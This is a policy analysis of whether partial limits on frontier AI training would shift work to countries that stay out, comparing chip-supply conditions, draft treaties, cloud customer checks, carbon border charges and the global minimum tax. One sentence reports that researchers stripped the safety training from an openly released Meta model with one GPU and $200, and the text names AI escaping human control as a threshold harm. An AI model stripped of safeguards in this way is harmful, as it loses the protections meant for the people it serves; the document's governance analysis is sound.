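Limits that covered most frontier AI work would probably reduce the world's total, because other countries could replace only part of what stopped. That reduction would help if harm grows with the amount of work, even if some work moved abroad. But if one reckless developer could cause a disaster, limits could make that disaster more likely by concentrating work in a country that refuses to join. They might still postpone it, which would be valuable if people used the time to make AI safer.

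### Current coverage

No binding agreement limits frontier AI development worldwide. The EU, China and several American states have binding rules, but these mostly concern how companies test, disclose and release their models. They don't cap how much training a developer may do or how capable its models may become.

In September 2026 six American companies signed an accord at the White House, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

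Britain plans to negotiate a wider agreement, the Manchester Compact, in 2027 while it chairs the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and incidents, that independent experts can check developers' work, and that AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. None of these would directly limit how much frontier work a country hosts. Britain also intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

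The United States and China have agreed on less. At a summit in September they decided to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In November their presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* attributes the lack of progress to rivalry, with each power fearing that binding limits would restrain it more than the other. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments adopted at a 2023 AI safety summit, contained only one firm commitment, which was to meet again.

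A worldwide limit doesn't look close, so any limit that governments adopt soon will probably cover only some countries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to slow down, but he supports a pause only if it is global and verifiable and includes China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). In December, Gao Wen, who sits on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI, rejected American calls to slow down and said that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

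### The case that work would move to less careful places

AI companies have told governments that strict rules will send work abroad. OpenAI wrote to the British government in 2025 that companies decide where to train models based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance", and that talent will gather where the training happens. If that is right, a country that loses a training run may also lose the researchers and the next data center. Tech Nation, which represents British startups, reported that 43% of founders it surveyed were considering moving their headquarters out of the country. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites both submissions to dispute them.

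Researchers who favor regulation share this worry. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that a country acting alone could lose market share in computing, and with it some of its ability to see and address new risks. The big providers already have data centers in many countries, and customers can use them remotely, so work could move abroad fairly easily. The developers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to leave. The strongest version of the argument is therefore that a partial limit moves the most dangerous work out of sight of the governments that worry about it.

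But nobody has shown how much frontier AI work would move. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls for research on how strongly the computing market would respond to oversight, and Sastry and colleagues also list regulatory flight as a question to study. The industry's predictions go further than its evidence. OpenAI has an interest in lighter rules and has not left any jurisdiction because of them. The British founders had not decided to move, and were considering moving only their headquarters.

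American politicians often make a different argument that sounds similar. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. His argument, like Trump's warning about delayed data centers, doesn't depend on any work moving elsewhere.

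### The case that little would move

Two things could keep leakage low. The first is that frontier AI depends on chips that few companies can make. Sastry and colleagues compare them with the specialized goods that governments control to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. A country that wanted to host displaced work would depend on the same few firms, most of them in the United States or allied countries. However, Sastry and colleagues warn that denying countries chips encourages smuggling, the use of larger numbers of weaker chips, and eventually a separate supply chain.

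The second is that complying with rules may be cheaper than moving. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes the belief that safety rules slow developers enough to matter in a race between countries. It cites Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap with the United States mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration and rigid labor markets. It also points out that reviews can become faster. The US drug regulator's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in recent years.

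Some of the article's other evidence is weaker. IBM reported that data standards cut the time it needed to clear outside data for use by 58%, but IBM was describing its own program. In a survey, 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, not AI. The article also acknowledges that badly designed rules can be expensive, citing American banking rules that raised the sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

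If leads in AI last only months, as the article argues, even a moderate delay of six months could use up a developer's entire lead. The article reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about that long during a mandatory security assessment, although most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks.

The argument is strongest for rules on testing and disclosure, which let a company continue working at some extra cost. If countries halted or capped training, only the shortage of chips and sites elsewhere would keep the work from moving.

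### The case for buying time

A limit that pushes some work abroad may still be worth having if it slows the most advanced work. In a related argument, Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, says the United States could deliberately run frontier research below full speed, for example by capping the compute that developers spend on it, while people continue to use existing AI. Parrack argues that the country's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, which amounts to a lead of several years. Slowing research would instead give up its research lead, which is only a few months.

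The same reasoning can apply to leakage. If displaced work takes years to rebuild abroad, governments and researchers have those years to prepare. A slowdown by the leaders may also slow everyone else, because followers learn from published research and released models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a paper by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, which says that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up to it. If the leaders slowed down, a country outside the limits that had been catching up would have to do the harder work itself.

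The main objection is that a large lead in compute hasn't always produced a large lead in models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that, in a ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China at about that time. Users' votes may not capture differences on the hardest tasks, but a rival still seems able to come close with much less hardware. If so, pacing could hurt the United States more than Parrack expects, and less work might have to move to a holdout before it became dangerous.

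### The case that rules would spread

Bradford's Brussels effect suggests that the group of covered countries, which the cases above treat as fixed, can grow. The high cost of training a frontier model should strengthen this effect, since it gives developers more reason to make a single version for every market. Governments can also copy each other's rules directly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* mentions the British "regulatory sandbox", which was introduced in 2015 to let financial companies test new products under supervision and has spread to more than fifty countries.

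However, the sandbox helps companies bring products to market, so a government can copy it to attract business, while a cap on training would deter business. Product rules also may not cover models that developers keep for their own research, where the most advanced work may happen. Permissive policies can spread too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes American pressure on allies to loosen their AI rules. This case is therefore stronger for safety testing of models on sale than for limits on developing them.

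Britain has decided to wait for an international agreement. A country that legislates first risks losing business, but if every country waits, there will be no law for others to copy.

### Cumulative harm and threshold harm

People who agree about how much work would move can still disagree about whether a partial limit is worthwhile, because they have different harms in mind. Some harms grow with the total amount of activity. Carbon emissions from data centers are the simplest example, and AI-generated misinformation is roughly similar. Other harms stay small until someone builds a system powerful enough to help make a biological weapon or escape human control, and then one such system may be enough to cause serious harm.

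Suppose the world does 100 units of frontier work. A group of countries that hosts 90 of them stops all its work, and 30% of it, or 27 units, reappears in the one country outside the group. (The United States and China together have about 89% of the world's advanced AI computing, so coverage of 90% would require both of them.)

| | No limit | Limit without leakage | Limit with 30% leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
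| Covered countries | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Holdout | 10 | 10 | 37 |
| World total | 100 | 10 | 37 |
| Does the holdout reach 30? | No | No | Yes |

If harm is cumulative and each unit does the same harm everywhere, the limit reduces total harm by 63%. By the backfire condition, total harm would rise only if the holdout were so careless that each unit did more than 3.3 times as much harm there as in the covered countries.

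Suppose a disaster requires 30 units of work in one place. The holdout could not have caused one with its original 10 units, but it can with 37. The limit has created a danger in the holdout even though it removed most of the world's frontier work.

Whether the limit leaves the world worse off depends on how many units each developer in the covered countries had before. If six careful developers had 15 units each, none could have caused the disaster, so the limit created the danger. If one of them already had 40 units, the danger existed before, and the limit moved it to another country. In that case, the world is worse off only if the holdout is more likely to make the fatal mistake.

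The threshold also changes which leakage rates are acceptable. The holdout stays below 30 units only if fewer than 20 of the 90 move there, a leakage rate below about 22%. The earlier estimate for leakage within multinationals under Europe's carbon price was below that limit, at most 14%, but the estimate for China's mining ban was above it, at 31% from American electricity use alone.

Extending coverage helps less than one might expect. If the group grew to cover 95 units and 30% still leaked, the holdout would have 5 units of its own and 28.5 from elsewhere, a total of 33.5. To help more, a larger group would also have to lower the leakage rate, which it might do by leaving fewer suitable places to go. But the original example assumes that all the displaced work goes to one place. If three countries that started with nothing split it equally, each would receive only 9 units.

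### What a delay is worth

Work moves gradually. If the 27 units reach the holdout at a steady 9 a year, the holdout crosses the threshold after a little over two years. Suppose that without the limit, a developer in the covered countries would have crossed it in six months. The limit then delays the crossing by more than a year and a half, though it doesn't prevent it.

The threshold may also fall over time. Sastry and colleagues point out that as methods improve, reaching a given level of capability takes less compute each year, even though the most capable models use more. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites an estimate that the cost of matching GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, fell by about 70% a year between 2020 and 2022. If the work needed for a disaster fell that fast, the threshold would drop from 30 units to 9 in a year, and the holdout would cross it in about 11 months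 even without any displaced work. With leakage of 9 units a year, it would take about 7 months.

When methods improve quickly, leakage makes less difference than it first appears to. In this example, it shortens the delay by only about four months, because a country with 10 units would soon have become dangerous anyway. The limit also provides a much shorter delay when methods improve quickly. But the 70% figure comes from a period when the leading developers were working at full speed, and it reflects cheaper hardware as well as better methods. If a halt stopped most of the research behind those improvements, the threshold would fall more slowly and the delay would last longer.

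### Where the views disagree

The two sides disagree partly about how fast work can relocate, and each may be right about a different amount of work. A developer could probably restart one training run on rented chips abroad within weeks, but replacing the American industry would take years. Which estimate matters depends on whether one run is enough to produce a dangerous model or whether that also requires thousands of experiments and a large research staff. Some of the best evidence on speed would be records of how much capacity Chinese developers rented after they lost access to Nvidia's chips, and how soon they rented it.

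People also disagree about how careful the holdout would be. China wants to keep developing AI but may still take risk seriously. It has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites an assessment that they are "quite heavy-handed". But those rules apply only to products for the public, so they reveal little about how Chinese developers handle their most advanced internal models. Displaced work also might not go to China, which has too few chips for its own developers. A data center in Canada or Finland is not obviously more dangerous than one in Texas, where developers work partly under voluntary promises. To judge the holdout's caution, a government would need to compare developers' tests, security and willingness to stop in each country, both before and during training.

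Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If even careful developers can't make such systems safe, moving the work to a less careful country adds less danger than the relocation argument assumes. How much work is done and when someone reaches the threshold would then matter more than where the work is done.

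Whether one developer could cause a disaster alone is harder to establish, because the evidence has to come before any disaster happens. Tests of what individual models can do are the most direct evidence. If a single model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, one careless developer or one stolen copy is enough. Some dangers may not need a frontier developer. Sastry and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, a specialized model, used less than a hundredth of GPT-4's compute and predicted the shapes of proteins better than people could. They add that researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's openly available models with one GPU and $200. A limit on frontier training would do little about such dangers, even if no work moved to other countries.

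A two-year delay helps if researchers use it to find safety methods that work, or if governments use it to bring the holdout into an agreement. It does harm if the covered countries merely wait while the holdout trains its own staff and builds its own chip industry. If the safety methods that the institute now finds inadequate have improved steadily, more time should help. Some safety research needs access to advanced models, which favors limits that let developers keep studying and using the models they already have.

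## What measures keep restricted work from moving?

A restriction pushes less work elsewhere when it controls something the work needs in any location, such as chips, rented servers or customers. For frontier AI, chips offer the most control, because few companies can make them and developers must keep buying new ones. Trade penalties and minimum taxes can also discourage countries from hosting displaced work, but they suit moderate rules better than bans, and a large country that refuses to cooperate can weaken them.

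### Making chip supply conditional

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using access to chips as a reward for regulating AI. Each country would require its developers to assess risks before large training runs and to accept audits of their data centers. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check that countries enforced these rules. Members of a separate agreement, similar to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would then sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that passed this check. A country that failed could regain access by complying later. The purpose is to stop any country from becoming a "compute haven" whose weak rules attract developers, much as tax havens attract profits.

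The agreement could start with few members, because the companies that dominate chipmaking are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks a registry of who owns which chips could begin with reports from six companies. The agreement would have little effect on ordinary electronics, since about one in 400,000 chips is a top AI chip. Later chips might verify their own location or allow authorities to restrict them remotely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses Belfield's agreement as a model for a treaty, but cautions that treaty inspectors would need quite different things from such hardware than a national regulator would.

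Withholding chips takes effect gradually. The world's AI computing has recently grown 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a country that received no new chips would lose about 70% of its share in one year and 90% in two. But its old chips would still work and might be enough for a frontier training run, and better methods would let the same chips train more capable models each year. Withholding chips is therefore better at stopping a country from keeping up with the leaders than at stopping it from ever building models that reach a fixed level of danger.

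The United States has already used chips to bargain with the United Arab Emirates, which accepted conditions on security and ties with China in return. Those conditions did not cover how developers train or test models, so the case does not show that a country would accept strict safety rules to get chips.

Chip smuggling is a bigger problem than it seemed in 2024, when Belfield wrote that most assessments considered it small. SemiAnalysis has since estimated that enough restricted chips reached China to draw 1.5 gigawatts. Belfield's expectation that a rival supply chain was years or decades away has held up so far, since Huawei still produces far less computing power than Nvidia. A country that is offered chips on conditions has less reason to build its own than one that is banned from getting them, provided it trusts the offer to last.

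The proposal would also divide countries into those that may have advanced chips and those that may not. The NPT is often criticized for a similar division. Belfield expects big importers without strong AI rules, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, to resent the limits. He also thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies without China. In that case, the agreement might stop Western developers from moving to the Gulf but would do little to restrict China's own developers.

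### How draft treaties treat countries that stay out

Published drafts of a treaty on advanced AI differ widely on how to treat countries that don't join. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would prohibit AI systems above 10<sup>24</sup> operations in member countries. Any country could join, but the treaty's main obligations include no trade penalties or chip embargo against those that don't. A developer could therefore move to a country outside the treaty and keep importing chips.

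*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 10<sup>24</sup> limit but is much stricter with outsiders. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead the proposed agreement, and members would by default refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to nonmembers. Members would also need authorization to sell them many other chips, including kinds used in phones and cars. Staying out could therefore seriously harm even a country with no interest in frontier AI.

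Under the draft, outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, but inspectors would monitor their use. Members would also have to stop their companies and residents from assisting prohibited research anywhere. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in another to operate chips in a third.

In a later post about countries that don't join, MIRI adds incentives. Members would get access to shared computing for approved uses, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. The coalition would fund safer jobs for AI researchers, which would make it more expensive for outsiders to hire them. It would also ban imports of AI services from nonmembers so their developers could not undercut companies that follow the rules.

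If sanctions fail, the draft permits members to sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware in countries that never signed. It justifies this as self-defense, but a treaty doesn't normally bind countries outside it, and lawyers dispute whether a state may strike before an attack is imminent. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. A government that doubts this would see two great powers using force to protect their lead. A strike could also start a war. The draft makes force a last resort and requires an executive council to review it, but the council's first members would be the United States and China, the countries most able to carry out a strike.

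Members could leave after giving 12 months' notice, during which they would have to surrender or disable their large chip clusters. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months for a somewhat different treaty that NATO countries and China would sign. The shorter period is a response to leakage. If an outsider acquired enough chips to catch up, members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead, and the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months. With 12 months' notice, the outsider could have an eight-month head start. But a shorter notice period also makes it easier for a member to leave for selfish reasons. A longer period is less risky under Scher and colleagues' treaty because they expect members to stop the outsider.

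### Checking cloud customers

Banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of computing. Providers already bill by the number of chips and hours, which they can use to estimate a customer's total operations. A customer whose total crossed a threshold would have to prove its identity. The provider would report customers that matched a high-risk profile, and the government could require the provider to stop serving them.

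Rented chips are easier to control than exported ones because a cloud company can end a customer's access at any time, while a seller can't recall a chip that has left the country. Egan and Heim therefore oppose banning Chinese customers from the cloud altogether, which could push those customers toward foreign providers or Chinese chips.

Customers can evade the checks by splitting their work. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 130 million chip-hours on H100s. If a developer divided it equally among ten providers, each would see only 13 million, so the providers would have to share information to notice the run. Shell companies could also hide that the orders came from the same developer. The scheme would also not cover developers that own their data centers, unless the duty applied to companies' own use of computing.

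There is little experience to judge by. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have made American cloud companies identify foreign customers, but had not finished it when President Joe Biden left office. The November 2026 rule on remote access gives data centers abroad a strong reason to find out who controls their customers, since their supply of chips may depend on it. In banking, similar duties led some banks to drop whole groups of customers in poorer countries because checking them cost more than their business was worth. Cloud providers might do the same to small companies in places that the US government considers risky.

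### Authority over the companies that run data centers

A government can regulate its own companies' operations abroad as well as buildings on its territory. Trump's threatened tax on overseas data centers would rely on this authority over companies. How far that authority extends depends on which companies run the world's data centers.

For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) compiled a dataset of 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, which they presented at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They searched for projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool, ran further searches where it found nothing clear, and checked every entry by hand. For each project they recorded the operator's home country, counting both companies that ran the site and those that provided its cloud services. They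 used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

(The table omits operators from other countries, which ran about 12% of the projects but almost none of the investment.)

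The United States hosts 54% of the capacity of the world's largest data centers. Richardson and colleagues add 48% of the remaining 46% and conclude that American authority could reach about 76% of the world's computing. For AI chips alone, the starting point should be higher, because about 75% of AI computing is in the United States. Another 14% is in China, which leaves 11% elsewhere. If American companies run 56% of that 11%, American authority could reach about 81% of AI computing.

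The extra 6 percentage points matter because displaced American work would probably go to those data centers. In the earlier example of an American halt, developers could quickly rent 66,000 chips abroad and finish a training run in 82 days. If the halt also covered sites that American companies operate abroad, they could rent only about 29,000 of those chips, and the same run would take 186 days.

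These figures are rough. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf deals and much of Johor's growth. Over a third of the investment has no known operator, and projects in China are hard to find. The standard search question asked about "sovereign" projects and partnerships with large companies, which may have favored well-known American firms. Investment is also an imperfect measure of capacity, since some planned projects will never open.

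Host countries may not accept this authority. Many governments want local data centers so that foreign powers can't control their computing. If Washington ordered an American company to end a customer's training run in India, the Indian government might order it to continue. Frequent orders would give countries a reason to favor local operators, which would reduce American influence. But changing operators would take time, because companies from the host country were confirmed to run projects accounting for only 11% of the investment in the dataset.

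### Certifying countries instead of companies

A market-access rule such as the EU's AI Act applies to each company that sells in a market. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes applying a similar rule to whole countries. An international body would certify that a country enforces agreed standards for civilian AI. Certified countries would then ban imports from uncertified countries if AI was used in producing the goods. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialized chips.

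A country that hoped to attract developers with weak rules would therefore put its other exports at risk. If its exports to certified countries earned 50 a year in profit and the developers brought in 2, it would do better to adopt the standards. The threat would work best on small trading economies, and less well on a country with a huge home market or a developer that kept its best models for its own research or the military.

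One precedent comes from international finance, where the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, publishes a "gray list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering. In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. Countries often tighten their laws to get off the list. But listing also hurts people who had nothing to do with money laundering. An AI standard could similarly hurt a poor country with too few trained regulators, even if it had no AI industry.

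Customs officers would have trouble enforcing the import ban because they can't tell by looking at a car part whether an uncertified model helped design it. As more companies use AI, the ban could cover nearly everything an uncertified country sells. That would make the ban simpler to apply, but also close to a full embargo, and the country would probably respond with its own tariffs.

### Climate clubs and Europe's border charge

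In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus studied how severe such penalties need to be. He modeled 15 regions deciding whether to adopt a common carbon price. Each would pay for its own emission cuts but share the benefit with the whole world, so each preferred to let the others act. Without penalties, the only stable groups cut emissions very little. Nordhaus then let members charge a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. A tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region when the carbon price was $25 a ton, but even a 10% tariff did not achieve full participation when the price was $100.

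Suppose a country exports 60 a year to a club's members, and joining the club would have a net cost of 1.5 a year. If the country's exporters absorbed a 3% tariff, staying out would cost 1.8, so the country would join. If joining cost 5, it would stay out and accept the tariff. This is why a club may be able to enforce safety testing but struggle to enforce a halt, which could cost a country with an AI industry far more than a small tariff. Nonmembers can also retaliate, which reduces members' exports.

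The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism charges for a product's emissions instead of penalizing a whole country. It took full effect on January 1, 2026, for cement, iron and steel, aluminum, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates priced like the EU's emission allowances, with a deduction for any carbon price paid abroad. Certificate sales begin in February 2027 and will cover goods imported in 2026. Most importers of less than 50 tonnes a year are exempt.

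The charge starts low because it replaces the free allowances that the EU has used to prevent leakage, and the EU is withdrawing those slowly. If making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and an allowance costs €75, the full charge would be €150. A foreign steelmaker whose emissions match the EU's benchmark would face 2.5% of that in 2026, or €3.75, and the full amount only in 2034, so it is too early to tell how much leakage the charge prevents.

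The EU's carbon border charge may already be encouraging other countries to price carbon, since they can keep revenue that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to create its own emissions market. Russia challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization the same year, and India has also objected. Poor countries get no general exemption. The charge doesn't help European companies compete in markets outside the EU. Foreign producers can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

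The last problem would be worse for a border charge on AI. A developer could train one compliant model for the European market and a riskier one for everyone else. Customs officers can weigh steel, but a model's answers arrive over a network and don't show how the developer trained it. Regulators would have to rely on company records or inspections abroad.

### The global minimum tax

Countries can also agree on a standard that almost all of them apply. In 2021 more than 130 countries endorsed a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a company earns €100 in a country that taxes it at 5%, its home country can collect the other €10. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. The low-tax country gains little by keeping its rate at 5%, and many countries have introduced a "top-up" tax to collect the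 money themselves.

The United States helped negotiate the deal but never adopted it. In January 2025 Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States, and Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. The other G7 governments agreed in June to exempt US companies from the main international rules, and Congress dropped the tax. In January 2026 the wider group of more than 140 countries accepted the exemption.

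American companies still pay top-up taxes in the countries that have them, and they are subject to American minimum taxes on their foreign profits. But the main American rule averages a company's taxes across countries, so high taxes paid in one country can make up for low taxes in a tax haven. The agreement therefore still limits tax competition, but less for companies from the United States, which refused to take part.

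Countries with low taxes lost a way of attracting investment, though those with a top-up tax gained revenue. That revenue helps explain why the top-up taxes survived American pressure. A country that enforced an AI safety standard would have to fund inspections and might lose business, and it would earn no comparable income unless it charged developers a fee. If the United States can win an exemption from a tax that raises money for the countries enforcing it, it could probably win one from an AI standard too.

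### Bitcoin mining compared with AI

China could have slowed the move of Bitcoin mining by restricting exports of mining machines, since the leading manufacturers were Chinese. It allowed the exports, and its domestic aims did not require it to stop them. Even a complete ban would probably have only delayed the move. The manufacturers bought their most advanced chips from factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and the high rewards after the crackdown would have attracted new machine designers. The American chipmaker Intel began selling a mining chip in 2022.

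The other measures would have done less. Most miners owned their machines, so checks on cloud customers would have missed them. Mining pools could have checked their members, but miners can change pools quickly and hide their location behind foreign internet addresses. Governments could not have applied import bans or border charges to bitcoin from particular countries, because a bitcoin carries no record of where it was mined.

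A common tax on mining could have worked if every host country had applied it. In the earlier example, 100 machines shared a reward of 100 and each cost 1 to run. A worldwide tax of 0.25 per machine would have reduced the number of machines to 80 without giving any a reason to move. But if one country with enough cheap electricity had refused, new machines could have gone there until the total returned to 100.

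Restrictions can reach AI developers more easily than Bitcoin miners because AI developers want customers in large markets, often rent their computers, and need new chips every few years. The chip supply chain also makes it less damaging if a country refuses to join an agreement. Bitcoin miners needed only one permissive country to relocate, but an advanced AI chip usually requires an American design, a Taiwanese factory, Dutch machines and memory that mostly comes from South Korea. Any of these countries can hold up the supply, so one that refused to join still couldn't supply a compute haven without the others. This would change if China, or anyone else, learned to make competitive chips alone.
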